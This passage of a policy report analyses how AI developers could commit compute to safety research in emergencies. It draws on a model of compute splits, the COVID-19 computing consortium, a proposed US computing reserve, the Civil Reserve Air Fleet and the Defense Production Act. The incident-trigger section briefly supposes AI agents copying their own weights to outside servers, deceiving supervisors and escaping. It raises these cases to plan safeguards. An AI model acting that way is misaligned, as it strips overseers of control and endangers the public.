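When the compute comes from capability research, the pace of that research falls to the square root of 40/50, or 89 percent. The delay is smaller than this suggests because the developer's compute keeps growing. Research capacity doubles every 12 months, so at full speed the developer accumulates 1.83 units of it in 18 months (2 to the power of 1.5, minus 1). At 89 percent of that pace, reaching the same total takes as long as accumulating 2.04 units at full speed, which is 19.3 months. The extra learning time outweighs the longer exposure to danger, so the chance of catastrophe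 is about four percentage points lower than when the compute comes from customers.

Customers also lose 24 percent of their services because of the delay if they could use all the chips that capability research releases at the end, but only 13 percent if they could use none. Because of this difference, taking compute from customers causes the smaller loss only if they could later use more than 63.5 percent of the total compute.

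Other assumptions can also reverse the answer. The 63.5 percent figure applies when society is willing to lose 11.5 percent of customer services, about two months' worth. If society is willing to lose more than about 30 percent, customers have so little compute left that it becomes better to take compute from capability research, even if customers could later use every released chip. It also becomes better if extra compute quickly loses its value to customers, and Gan notes that short-run estimates of demand for AI services suggest it does. If safety research is much less productive than he assumes, the case for slowing capability research weakens, because the extra time produces little knowledge and exposes the developer to danger for longer.

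### When to move the compute, and when to commit

Gan's main comparison holds the loss to customers at 11.5 percent and leaves capability research unchanged. The developer can then raise safety's share of compute to a constant 14.8 percent, which lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. If it instead puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, the chance falls to 51.0 percent. The early allocation lowers the risk more because early safety knowledge reduces all later risk, and because customers lose less when there are fewer chips and the models are weaker.

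A much simpler schedule works nearly as well. The developer puts about 26 percent of its compute into safety research until it has made 30 percent of the capability gains, then goes back to 5 percent. This gives a 52.1 percent chance of catastrophe. A contract could state this schedule in two lines, but the parties would need to agree on a measure of capability to determine when to switch.

This early weighting seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's wish to slow down late. The disagreement depends largely on whether AI systems will greatly improve safety research. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of safety work is equally productive throughout. He finds that raising the safety share relative to customers' share over time could make sense only if productivity more than tripled over the period. The AI Futures Project expects advanced AI to help with alignment, and could easily expect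 an increase that large. But if it's wrong, waiting would waste the period when safety research does the most good.

Gan did not run the AI Futures Project's floors through his model. If they are put into his formulas, along with the group's assumption that safety work advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, the 18 months become about 28 and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 19 percent. Much of the improvement comes from the extra ten months of safety learning. The result shows how much more the floors would require than a ten-point transfer, but it depends on regulators being able to enforce them throughout and on no rival overtaking the developer.

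Gan finds that committing early loses little unless safety work also advances capability. Without that overlap, the regulator can work out in advance how much each split will hurt customers, and nearly the same split remains best whether safety research turns out to be productive or disappointing. If safety work does speed up capability, better models arrive sooner and offset some of the customers' losses, so the regulator could have set a larger safety share. At the 11.5 percent limit, if customers can use all the released chips, knowing about the overlap in advance would remove a worst-case shortfall of 5.9 percentage points. A trial floor of 5 percent with published results would be a way to learn about the overlap, with little sacrifice, before anyone fixes a larger commitment.

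The percentages are assumptions borrowed from the AI Futures Project, which "for the sake of example" put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent, falling to 40 percent under careful regulation. Gan treated the drop to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause and used it to set how productive safety research is in his model. He also assumes that the danger ends when the AI reaches its final level of capability. In a version where the danger continues afterwards, the probability of catastrophe is more than 99 percent under a fixed rule with the same loss to customers. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead of 75, the early-weighted rule reduces it to 14 percent.

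It is also a single-author paper. Its comparisons are more useful than its totals, especially the findings that a constant share wastes some of its potential and that the best source of compute depends on what customers could do with the chips. Gan's threshold for choosing between customers and capability research did not change when he changed the starting probability, so readers who reject his 75 percent can still use the threshold. They have less reason to accept the results if they doubt that more compute produces safety knowledge at close to his assumed rate.

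### If an incident is the trigger

The AI Futures Project would impose strict limits around a capability milestone, and Gan's model begins at the same milestone. The Institute for Progress comes closest to an incident trigger. One of its example thresholds is a misalignment incident, or a series of them, that causes a stated amount of harm, though it says it isn't proposing this. How harm is measured would matter a great deal, because an AI agent that copied its own weights to an outside server might cause no damage for weeks, and a clause triggered only by damage would activate too late.

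Senator Bernie Sanders tried to use incidents as a trigger for a pause in August 2026, in a letter that thezvi reproduces. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and the use of AI to create new viruses, and demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta honour their promises to pause. But those promises concerned capability levels and missing safeguards, and Anthropic had already withdrawn the one he quoted. He also asked only for a stop, so if the companies had agreed, they would still have had to decide what to do with the chips.

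A capability threshold gives some warning, since developers can watch test scores rise and begin with a 5 percent floor. After an incident, they may have only days, so the auditors, publication rules and list of safety projects would have to be in place beforehand. The AI Futures Project's trials therefore matter more for an incident clause than for the floors.

The temporary rule that sends all compute to customers could also make some incidents worse. It works if the danger comes from training a new model, but if a model already in wide use has been deceiving its supervisors, the rule would give that model more compute and more opportunities to cause harm. An incident clause should let the declaring body exclude the affected model from customer inference, even if this leaves some chips idle.

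Publication carries a similar risk, because research on how an agent escaped would also show how to escape again, and future models could learn from it. The AI Futures Project lets researchers request exceptions case by case, but in an emergency they would need permission to delay publication from the first day. They could publish after fixing the flaw. Until then, auditors would check that nobody was using the compute for capability research.

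A floor tied to capabilities can last for years because capabilities don't disappear, but a transfer tied to an incident is likely to be short because the provider will want its chips back when the incident ends. Gan's formulas suggest that a short transfer achieves much less than a lasting floor. If a developer moved ten percentage points of its compute from customers to safety research for the first two months of the 18-month period, the assumed chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. The same transfer in the last two months would reduce it only to about 74 percent.

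Those figures probably understate the value of an emergency transfer, because Gan's model includes no incidents short of catastrophe. Researchers who have just watched a model escape know which flaw to study, and two months of work on that flaw could be worth much more than two months of general research. But the figures are still a reason not to rely on an incident clause alone. A permanent floor of even 5 or 10 percent would keep safety teams staffed and supplied before an incident, so the teams could use the extra chips as soon as the chips arrived.

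## The COVID-19 computing consortium and the proposed US computing reserve

The 2026 proposals would mostly move compute within a single developer. The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium was closer to the loan in the example clause. Through it, companies, universities and government laboratories opened their supercomputers and cloud services to outside researchers in 2020. None of them had promised to do so beforehand. They formed the consortium after the pandemic had reached the United States, and its first project began about two weeks after the first discussions. US officials then tried to turn the consortium into a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve, which was still a pilot in 2025.

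### Two weeks from idea to first project

IBM and other supercomputing specialists started discussing how their machines could help on 11 March 2020. Several organisations had already begun separate efforts. For example, the National Science Foundation (NSF) had offered researchers time on the machines it funds, and Google was giving away cloud credits. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) recount how they and others combined these efforts in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*. IBM took the idea to the national laboratories that weekend and to the White House on 17 March. With the Department of Energy and the NSF, they recruited NASA, two universities, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise as founding members. The White House announced the consortium on 22 March. The first proposal arrived on 24 March, and work on the first project began two days later.

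The members agreed to a short statement of intent rather than signing contracts with each other. Under it, they would offer their machines and expertise to COVID-19 researchers free of charge, "at risk and without liability to each other". As Brase and colleagues describe it, the statement set no amount for these contributions, so a member could have honored it while giving very little.

The organisers also built on an existing NSF programme, XSEDE, which already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year for time on academic supercomputers. Its staff adapted the process within days. Researchers submitted proposals online, and scientific reviewers judged each project's likely benefit, its technical feasibility, the team's experience, how much computing it needed and whether it needed a supercomputer. A second committee, made up of representatives of the organisations providing the machines, then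 matched approved proposals to suitable systems. Researchers could request a machine they already knew.

Finally, the researcher signed the host's usual agreement and received an account. The organisers had expected this step to be slow, but the hosts gave it priority and it typically took a day or two. This is encouraging for a clause with a 72-hour deadline, but only if the review process and reviewers are in place before the 72 hours begin.

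### What the researchers received

The consortium began with more than 300 petaflops of supercomputer capacity, where one petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. By July 2020 it had more than 65 active projects, and Japan's Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer, had joined, according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020). The consortium eventually grew to 43 members with more than 600 petaflops and about 50,000 graphics processors. Reviewers considered over 200 proposals, and the consortium supported more than 115 projects.

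The 600 petaflops figure is the total capacity of the machines to which members offered access, not the computing that researchers used. Most of these machines had other users, and the consortium had no shared accounting system to record usage, which its organisers later regretted. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much compute recipients got in the best-known example of emergency compute sharing, and the same is true of OpenAI's 20 percent pledge.

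Some of the projects produced useful results. A University of Tennessee team identified three approved drug compounds that made live coronavirus less infectious in experiments. Duke University researchers simulated how hospitals could split one ventilator between patients with different lungs, and used the work to apply for emergency authorisation from the US drug regulator. By the end of 2021 the projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products.

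However, Brase and colleagues call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects close to patient care could have helped soonest, but they were less successful than basic research on the virus. The medical teams had less experience with supercomputers and only limited access to patient data, and the consortium had few connections to front-line hospitals. Free computing mostly helped scientists who already knew how to use it, so the results could be similarly disappointing if an AI developer lent chips to a government institute with few machine-learning engineers.

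Without contracts covering confidentiality and intellectual property, the consortium could support only open, publishable research, which probably kept out some companies developing treatments. The organisers would also have liked advance permission to use government supercomputers for the emergency, and earlier contact with the health and disaster agencies.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) reports that diverting machines and staff to pandemic work delayed other research projects. Some of the computing capacity that providers gave therefore came from their regular users, much as an AI developer could meet a compute promise by tightening its customers' usage limits.

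### The plan for a permanent reserve

The Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates federal science policy, published this blueprint in October 2021. It wanted agreements in place before the next emergency, and modelled the reserve on the US reserve air fleet, under which airlines promise planes to the military. A programme office would recruit providers from government, industry and universities, negotiate terms with them and keep a system for reviewing proposals ready between emergencies. The reserve would include support staff and volunteer experts as well as computers. It would also cover sensitive work, such as cybersecurity, that the consortium could not support.

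The programme office would write criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve. A separate federal body, which the Council did not name, would approve each activation. The office could also request activation in a crisis that met none of the criteria. This makes the reserve less likely to go unused when it is needed, but makes it harder for providers to know in advance what they are agreeing to.

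In the most original part of the plan, the reserve could pay for extra capacity when a federally funded computing centre bought a new machine. Suppose a centre is buying 1,000 processors and the reserve pays for 200 more. In ordinary years, the centre would use all 1,200 for its own research. In an emergency, it would have to hand over many more than the reserve paid for, perhaps 600. The Council did not set the emergency share, but it estimated that 20 percent extra capacity would be enough.

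This gives a provider a reason to sign early, because it benefits every year, even without an emergency. The provider has less reason to deliver in an emergency, because by then it already has its extra processors, and the Council proposed no penalty for refusing. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had suggested during the consultation that providers should not be able to opt out once their resources matched a need.

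Running the reserve would have cost about $2 million a year for the office and another $2 million for software to connect the machines. The extra capacity would have cost far more, at 20 percent of each participating agency's spending on computing. The Council also wanted at least one exercise a year, so that the people who run the machines would already know the emergency specialists who would use them.

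### Why it remained a pilot

The government set up a pilot programme office, and in August 2024 it held a one-day exercise in which 20 experts discussed how the reserve might respond to a huge leak of liquid natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and to an eruption of Mount Rainier. Neither scenario involved AI, and no cloud company took part. In December 2024, more than three years after the blueprint, Cohen and Patel (2024) described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity" in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*.

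Legal authority was the main obstacle. To share its machines or data with another agency, an agency may need a formal agreement, and sometimes new legislation or an order from the executive. The experts thought that this could take months even during a crisis, whereas engineers could solve the technical problems fairly quickly with enough effort. The experts also had not settled which emergencies the reserve should respond to. The US disaster agency had more than a dozen open at the time, too many for the reserve to handle, but a reserve that waited for another pandemic might sit unused for decades. It was also unclear whether the reserve should help with urgent operations, such as planning evacuation routes, or only with research.

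Progress after that seems to have been slow. The researchers, officials and companies at the DECIDE workshop (2025), held in March of that year, still found a "clear need to create and establish" the reserve. The workshop is the latest activity listed on the web page of NITRD, the federal computing research programme that hosts the pilot office. The page gives pre-approved access and standby infrastructure as goals. The reserve had probably still not begun operating by late 2026, and nobody appears to have paid for the extra 20 percent of capacity.

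The published case for the reserve also comes largely from people who ran the consortium. Manish Parashar, for instance, helped create the consortium, co-wrote its history, worked on the blueprint and helped organise the 2025 workshop. He and his colleagues know the subject better than almost anyone, but their agreement that the country needs a reserve is not independent evidence. No agency with a large budget seems to have wanted the reserve as much as they did.

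In March 2020 volunteers built a working scheme in a week without contracts, while officials with years to prepare the reserve did not produce one. This is awkward for anyone who favours advance commitments, but the volunteers may have had an easier task. Each laboratory only had to admit some new users to its own machines, at a time when the White House wanted results and few people would have objected. The reserve's planners needed agencies to accept obligations, so they had to settle questions of authority, confidentiality and cost that the consortium could leave open. Those questions will be harder to leave open in an AI emergency, when the recipients may need to study a company's most valuable model.

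### Emergency access in Europe

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys and runs supercomputers for the European Union and participating countries, has a simpler arrangement. Researchers normally apply for time through open calls, and independent experts evaluate their proposals. Under the access policy presented in April 2021 (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2021), the Governing Board can also grant "a small percentage" of time without a call, for strategic European initiatives or in an emergency.

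The Board controls the EU's share of time on these machines, so it does not need to persuade a provider. It is both provider and declaring body, which avoids most of the contract problems that delayed the American reserve. But the rule, as presented, does not specify the small percentage or how to determine whether there is an emergency, so no researcher could count on receiving a given amount.

It is unclear whether the Board has ever used the emergency exception, but it has used the one for strategic initiatives. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2024) approved access for 2025 and 2026 on those grounds for Destination Earth, a project to build a detailed digital model of the planet. During the pandemic, a separate European initiative run by PRACE, a partnership of supercomputing centres, worked alongside the American consortium.

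### The consortium next to an AI data centre

Comparing the consortium's capacity with that of a modern AI data centre can easily mislead, because the two are measured in different kinds of arithmetic. Scientific simulations usually store each number in 64 bits, since small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. AI models need less precision, so developers train them in 16 bits or fewer, and chips can do many more of these simpler operations each second. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 67 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) in 64-bit arithmetic and about 990 in 16-bit.

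Colossus 1, the xAI data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent in 2026, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, all of which the table counts as H100s. Brase and colleagues do not give the numerical precision of the consortium's 600 petaflops, but supercomputer ratings normally refer to 64-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit row assumes that all 50,000 of the consortium's graphics processors were V100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip when the consortium formed, at 125 teraflops each.

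| Precision | Consortium | Colossus 1 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit, for simulations | 600 petaflops | About 20,000 petaflops | 33 |
| 16-bit, for AI | About 6,250 petaflops | About 297,000 petaflops | 48 |

Dividing the data centre's 16-bit figure by the consortium's 64-bit figure would give a ratio of almost 500, which exaggerates the difference at least tenfold. The 64-bit ratio of 33 is probably also too high, because some newer AI chips are designed with less 64-bit performance so they can do more low-precision work.

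Even on the fairer comparison, 43 organisations together offered only about a fiftieth of the AI capacity of one data centre. Their machines would equal roughly 6,300 H100s for AI work, under 4 percent of the 170,000 in the example clause. National laboratories have since installed much faster machines, but a reserve built from public supercomputers would still have little capacity compared with the leading developers. It could support many useful safety experiments on smaller models, but would be unlikely to replace a loan of compute from a company such as Google.

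### What would change for AI developers

Many of the consortium's projects suited borrowed machines. One team at Mount Sinai used a supercomputer to make 35 billion predictions about pairs of drugs. Researchers can generally split a search of this kind into separate jobs and run them on whatever machines are free. Safety researchers could do the same with some of their work, such as running thousands of tests on a small model. Retraining a frontier model to remove a dangerous behaviour is less suited to borrowed machines, because the chips have to work in sync in a secure data centre.

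The providers also had little to lose. Public laboratories don't sell most of their machine time, and the cloud companies could choose how much to donate. The White House announcement gave them good publicity at a time when helping was popular. Goodwill was enough in 2020, but it may not persuade an AI developer to give up a tenth of its chips for 60 days, which could cost the developer billions of dollars in sales.

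The consortium's recipients also did not compete with its providers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM are rivals in cloud computing, but they were all helping university scientists, and none had to put its own secrets on another's machines. An AI scheme could likewise send compute to a government institute or academic researchers, which would avoid much of the difficulty of a loan between developers. The recipients would then need access to the model that caused the emergency. The consortium is not a precedent for that, because it supported only work that researchers could publish.

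The consortium's gradual end may also be hard to repeat. Cohen and Patel report that it wound down as applications dwindled. Experts at the 2024 exercise likewise preferred a gradual end for the reserve, with a time limit that recipients would know from the start. But a provider losing revenue every day would want a fixed end date, and safety researchers in the middle of an experiment would have good reason to resist one. The clause should therefore say who can extend the loan and for how long.

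The emergency could also disable the reserve. Hewlett Packard Enterprise raised this risk in the 2021 consultation, and it is a bigger concern in an AI emergency than in a volcanic eruption. If AI agents have broken into a cloud provider's network, that provider's chips may be unsafe to use just when researchers need them. Using several providers would be safer than relying on a single data centre.

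The blueprint's payment method could make a promise more attractive to AI developers, but it would be expensive. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, paying for an extra 20 percent would cost about $3.6 billion a year, more than 40 times the annual budget the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI. The company could also use the extra chips for capability research between emergencies, so the subsidy might bring an emergency closer. The government could avoid this by reserving the subsidised chips for safety research in ordinary years, with a right to call on a larger share of the company's compute in an emergency. Safety teams would then already be using part of the capacity when the rest arrived.

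## The US reserve air fleet as a standby contract

The planners of the computing reserve modeled it on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the US government created in the early 1950s. Airlines promise aircraft and crews to the military for emergencies, and in return they can compete for the military's peacetime flights. The arrangement has nearly all of the nine parts in the example clause. The penalty is the vaguest part and seems to consist mostly of lost future business.

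### Stages, deadlines and inspections

The military asks for volunteers first. Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* explains that the government considers activation only when military aircraft and volunteers together can't carry everything the military needs to move. Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport flights, then asks the head of US Transportation Command to activate one of three stages. That commander decides, with the approval of the Secretary of War (until 2025, the Secretary of Defense).

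The aircraft numbers below come from *Military Readiness* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Each stage includes the aircraft in the stages before it.

| Stage | Intended for | Aircraft committed, October 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Minor regional crises and disaster relief | 78 |
| II | A major war | 291 |
| III | National mobilisation | 927 |

Aircraft and crews must be ready within 24 to 72 hours of receiving a mission, depending on the stage. The commander can activate part of a stage, such as its cargo aircraft. Airlines still operate and maintain their own planes and can refuse a mission because of operational risk.

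To join the international part of the fleet, an airline had to pledge at least 30 percent of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15 percent of its suitable cargo aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF)* (2006). The U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* gave the same minimums in 2014. Each aircraft needs four complete crews. Pilots who serve in the military reserves don't count towards the four, because their units could call them up in the same emergency. An AI developer could similarly double-count its engineers if it promised a rival the same people it would need to contain its own incident.

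Inspectors examine an airline's aircraft, training and maintenance before it gets a contract. Officials then review its safety record and finances every six months, and military pilots sometimes observe flights from the cockpit. The government therefore knows a good deal about the promised airlift before it needs to use it.

General Randall Reed, the head of Transportation Command, told the Senate that the fleet had grown to 29 airlines in October 2024, the most on record (*Statement of General Randall Reed*, 2026). He said activation would add 253 aircraft to the military's long-distance capacity. That figure may leave out part of the fleet, which had about 441 aircraft according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024). Despite the record number of airlines, the fleet has less than half as many aircraft as it had in 2002.

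### Why airlines sign and deliver

The government awards each airline points for the number, size and speed of the aircraft it pledges, and the points determine how much of the military's peacetime business the airline can bid for. The government pays no fee for keeping the aircraft on standby.

Suppose Airline A has 300 points, Airline B has 100, and the military plans to buy $600 million of flights. A can bid for $450 million and B for $150 million. If B doubles its pledge, its share rises to $240 million and A's falls to $360 million, even though A has changed nothing. Each airline therefore has a reason to pledge more than its rivals. This may help explain why airlines had pledged the cargo capacity of 227 jumbo jets by October 2002, when the military's plans required only 120.

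The reward costs the government little. Officials told GAO that the military would have bought these flights even without the reserve (*Military Airlift*, 1992). The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* generally reserves the military's international charter work for qualifying American carriers, and GAO found that only members of the fleet could bid. The contracts for October 2024 to September 2026 had a combined face value of about $4 billion, according to the defence association AFCEA.

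During an activation, the military pays for flights at rates agreed in advance, which cover the airlines' average costs plus a return on investment. The government also provides insurance, because commercial policies generally exclude war zones. An airline that refuses to fly puts its future business at risk.

The public descriptions of the fleet don't mention a fixed fine for refusing. An airline that refused without good reason would presumably be in breach of a federal contract and could lose it, along with the right to bid for peacetime work. It couldn't wait out the contract, because USTRANSCOM's *FY25 Award* (2024) extends the contracts through "any period of CRAF activation". The government also has compulsory powers, which the next section covers. The right to refuse because of operational risk is a possible loophole, though a sensible one for a company responsible for its crews.

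An airline's share of the points doesn't always match its share of the business. In 2002 one airline with over 100 large cargo planes held 41 percent of the cargo points but received about 4 percent of the peacetime cargo business, because the military mostly wanted Boeing 747s and the airline had none. Another airline, with ten 747-type aircraft, held 7 percent of the points and received 37 percent of the business. Airlines can transfer their points, so a large carrier can sell its share of the business to a smaller one that has the right planes. Even so, some cargo carriers told GAO they might reduce their pledges or leave the program.

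### The activations

The military has activated the fleet three times. The War Zone's *What The Civil Reserve Air Fleet Is And Why It’s Been Activated* lists the 2021 Afghan evacuation as the third activation, and there seem to have been none since.

| Date | Emergency | Stage | Aircraft called |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 1990 | Gulf War build-up | I | 41 |
| January to March 1991 | Gulf War and return of troops | II, in part | Roughly 45 more |
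| February 2003 | Invasion of Iraq | I, passenger aircraft only | Up to 47 |
| August 2021 | Evacuation from Afghanistan | I, in part | 18 |

The first activation was the largest and is still the main test of the contract. It lasted nine months, and the airlines carried nearly 700,000 passengers, or 64 percent of the total, and about a quarter of the air cargo. The military paid them about $1.5 billion. Air Force officials estimated that buying enough military aircraft to do the same work would have cost $15 billion to $50 billion.

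Four years earlier, in *Emergency Airlift* (1986), GAO had doubted that the fleet could meet the military's needs, partly because the military had tested it so little. But the airlines responded promptly when called on, as LMI's *Review of Strategic Mobility Programs* also found. They already flew for the military in ordinary years, which may have partly made up for the lack of testing.

The right to compel delivery can be useful even when nobody exercises it. Many airlines offered more aircraft than they owed. By mid-February 1991, the military had activated about 59 aircraft, based on pledges recorded later that year, but 104 were flying for it each day. Some airlines wanted the work, and others hoped that volunteering would spare them a Stage II activation. Airlines volunteered again in 2002 and met all of the military's needs in Afghanistan, which were equivalent to a Stage I activation.

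Many airlines also reported losing customers to foreign competitors or to American airlines outside the reserve. The activation covered Thanksgiving and Christmas, when the scheduled passenger airlines had no spare planes. Two cargo carriers said that some of their customers had to sign long-term contracts with foreign carriers to get their goods shipped, and so couldn't come back when the activation ended. The government didn't compensate anyone for lost market share. The airlines couldn't measure these losses because a recession was hurting them at the same time. Some charter airlines welcomed the military's business because of the recession.

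Airlines submitted claims of 99.1 million dollars for extra expenses such as hazard pay and delays. By September 1992 the military had settled 26.3 million of these claims for 18.7 million, with the rest outstanding. It had not specified in the contracts which expenses it would cover. Airlines also complained that aircraft sat idle after being called up. The military proposed to guarantee at least eight hours of use a day in future and to pay for long waits on the ground.

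Some airlines volunteered fewer planes before the fleet was activated because full insurance cover became available to every participant only on activation. An AI company that lent chips in the days before a formal declaration would face a similar risk, so a compute contract should cover the company's liability from the moment it starts helping.

Many airlines said they would consider smaller pledges unless the terms improved, and the next contracts were shortened from a planned three years to nine months. These threats don't seem to have weakened the fleet much, since it grew from 515 aircraft in 1991 to 927 in 2002. But the airlines now knew that activation was a real possibility, at a time when the military expected to have less peacetime business to offer them.

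The reserve air fleet's worst loss came from a bankruptcy rather than a refusal. The government had spent about $563 million modifying 19 of Pan Am's passenger planes to carry military cargo. Pan Am went bankrupt in January 1991, and 13 of those planes ended up with leasing companies, outside the reserve. The computing reserve's plan to pay for extra processors has the same weakness. A government that pays for chips in advance should secure a legal claim on them in case their owner fails.

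### An equivalent for compute

In December 2024, Congress extended the idea of a commercial reserve beyond aircraft by adding a Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve to the U.S. Code. The example below uses invented terms to show what a version for AI could look like.

| | Air fleet | Illustrative compute fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward in ordinary years | A right to bid for military flights | A right to bid for federal AI and cloud contracts |
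| Unit of the pledge | Capacity relative to a Boeing 747-100 | H100-equivalents, with extra credit for secure clusters |
| Staff | Four crews per aircraft | Engineers on call for each cluster, with no other emergency duty |
| First stage | Regional crisis | 1 percent of chips within 24 hours, to study one model |
| Second stage | Major war | 5 percent within 72 hours |
| Third stage | National mobilisation | 10 percent within 72 hours |
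| Payment when called | Average cost plus a return | The market rent for the chips, even if they sit idle |

An extra 850 million dollars a year in federal contracts would be enough to make signing worthwhile for Anthropic, if those contracts earn a profit of 10 percent. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic would lose about 2 billion dollars in sales if it gave up ten percent of its compute for 60 days. If the government paid only what that compute costs, about 300 million, Anthropic would be 1.7 billion worse off after an activation. With a 5 percent chance of activation each year, the expected loss is 85 million a year, which the profit on the extra contracts would cover.

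An extra 85 million dollars a year in profit from government business would not be enough to make Anthropic deliver in a declared emergency. Refusing would save the company 1.7 billion dollars, so it would take 20 years for the lost profits to outweigh the saving. To reduce that to five years, the government would have to buy about 3.4 billion dollars of extra services every year. Paying for the company's lost sales when the chips arrive would be cheaper. With a 5 percent chance of an emergency each year, the additional 1.7 billion would average 85 million a year, and the company would receive it only if it delivered.

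A cloud provider is a better match for the airline contract. It earns money by renting out chips, so a payment at the market rent would replace most of what it lost, though it would still have to take the chips from somebody. Cloud providers already sell some capacity at a discount on condition that they can reclaim it at short notice, and a reserve could start with that. A larger reserve would need customers' contracts to allow interruptions. The experience of 1991 suggests some of those customers would leave for providers outside the reserve, which is a reason to sign up all the large providers together.

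An industry body could take the government's place if it controlled enough spending. A joint promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to rent only from providers in the reserve would be a far larger reward than most agencies could offer, but competition law might not allow it.

Whoever pays for the commitments should use some of its routine compute purchases to run safety experiments on the pledged chips. US policy treats the military's peacetime flights partly as a way to "exercise the system", and routine experiments would likewise exercise the arrangements for reallocating compute.

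### Where the comparison fails

Aircraft are easier to check than compute. An inspector can identify an airliner by its registration number and examine it in person. A data centre's chips may all be present even though the provider has promised the same capacity to two customers, so an inspector would also need the scheduler's records and an unannounced test.

Aircraft are also easier to substitute for each other than AI chips are, though cargo handlers had to take apart and rebuild standard military pallets to fit them into planes smaller than a 747. Moving an AI program from Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs usually takes longer. A compute contract would therefore have to count each family of chips separately, or give fewer points to chips that the likely recipients can't use.

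The military is also an unusually important customer for some airlines, especially charter companies. The largest AI developers and cloud providers have so many other customers that a share of federal business may not persuade them to commit capacity. When chips are scarce, they can sell that capacity elsewhere. The air fleet is exposed to shortages too. Aviation Week's *USAF* reports that the Air Force's mobility chief warned that manufacturers are building too few large aircraft, which could make the reserve less dependable.

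The biggest difference is who uses the resource. An airline flies the military's passengers with its own crew and never hands its plane to a competitor. A cloud provider could do something similar by running experiments for a public institute. But a loan between rival developers would put one company's model weights in the other's data centre. After the Gulf War, airlines in the reserve objected to sharing much less. The Air Force had asked those that had bid jointly to certify each other's expense claims, which would have required them to show competitors their costs.

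## Government powers over compute and cooperation between rivals

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the US president direct private industry for national defence. The government could fall back on it if an airline broke its reserve contract and refused to fly. AI developers have no such contract, so in an AI emergency the government would probably have to start with the Act. It could use the Act to buy computing capacity ahead of other customers, but its power to make one developer hand chips to another is much less certain. Rivals that voluntarily arranged to lend computing capacity could face challenges under competition law, although the Act offers them some protection.

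### Priority orders and allocation

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can attach a priority rating to an order, and the supplier must fill it before its unrated orders. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this power the Act's "workhorse" and notes that agencies regularly use it for software and IT services. A company with a rated order can pass the rating on to its own suppliers. GAO's *Defense Production Act* describes six systems for issuing such orders, each run by an agency that knows the industry it covers. The Commerce Department's system covers most industrial goods and would presumably cover cloud computing.

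The allocation power goes further, letting the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what terms, if he thinks national defence calls for it. The government used it to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and has barely used it since.

Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says that under current law the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* explains that Congress has extended "national defence" to include natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies. An AI system running on servers outside its developer's control would probably qualify.

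The government can't use the Act to seize a data centre, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It also can't use the Act to draft safety researchers, because the priority power excludes employment contracts. The closest provision for staff lets the president set up a pool of industry executives who volunteer for government service. An advance commitment that covers staff would therefore provide help that the government can't require under the Act.

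A supplier receives its normal price for a rated order and may not charge the government more than comparable customers. At an assumed price of $2.50 per H100-hour, the 245 million chip-hours in the example clause would cost about $610 million. A cloud provider would lose little at that price. The customer whose chips the government took would lose more and probably couldn't sue, because the Act protects companies from damages for breaking a contract to comply with an order under it. If Microsoft filled a government order with chips that OpenAI had been renting, OpenAI would bear most of the loss.

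The government can also pay for extra capacity before an emergency, much as the computing reserve's planners wanted to. Under Title III of the Act, Congress must ordinarily pass a law to authorize purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million to fix one industrial shortfall. At the assumed price, that amount would rent about 14,000 H100s for 60 days, less than a tenth of the example loan.

### Whether the Act covers cloud computing

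On a plain reading, the Defense Production Act covers chips as materials, cloud computing as a service and data centres as facilities. In CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, argued that the Act is a tool of national security because AI depends on computing capacity and the Act can secure and prioritise the supply of that capacity. He thought allocation might be better kept for emergencies, however. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that a president could use the Act to buy graphics processors for a public cloud. A partial precedent is President Biden's 2023 order, which used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on training and safety tests. Republicans called the order overreach, and it has since been rescinded.

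Most objections to a broad reading of the Act concern how far an old and rarely tested power extends. Baker doubts that the Act clearly lets officials demand a product that a company doesn't normally make, although some agencies think it does. Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court has become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under ambiguous laws. The Commerce Department's regulations also let a company reject a rated order for a service it doesn't perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

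Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips by the hour, so a priority order would require them to supply something they already sell. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their models. If the government ordered either to supply bare chips to a rival, the company could object that it doesn't offer that service. xAI would find this harder to argue, because it rents whole data centres to Anthropic.

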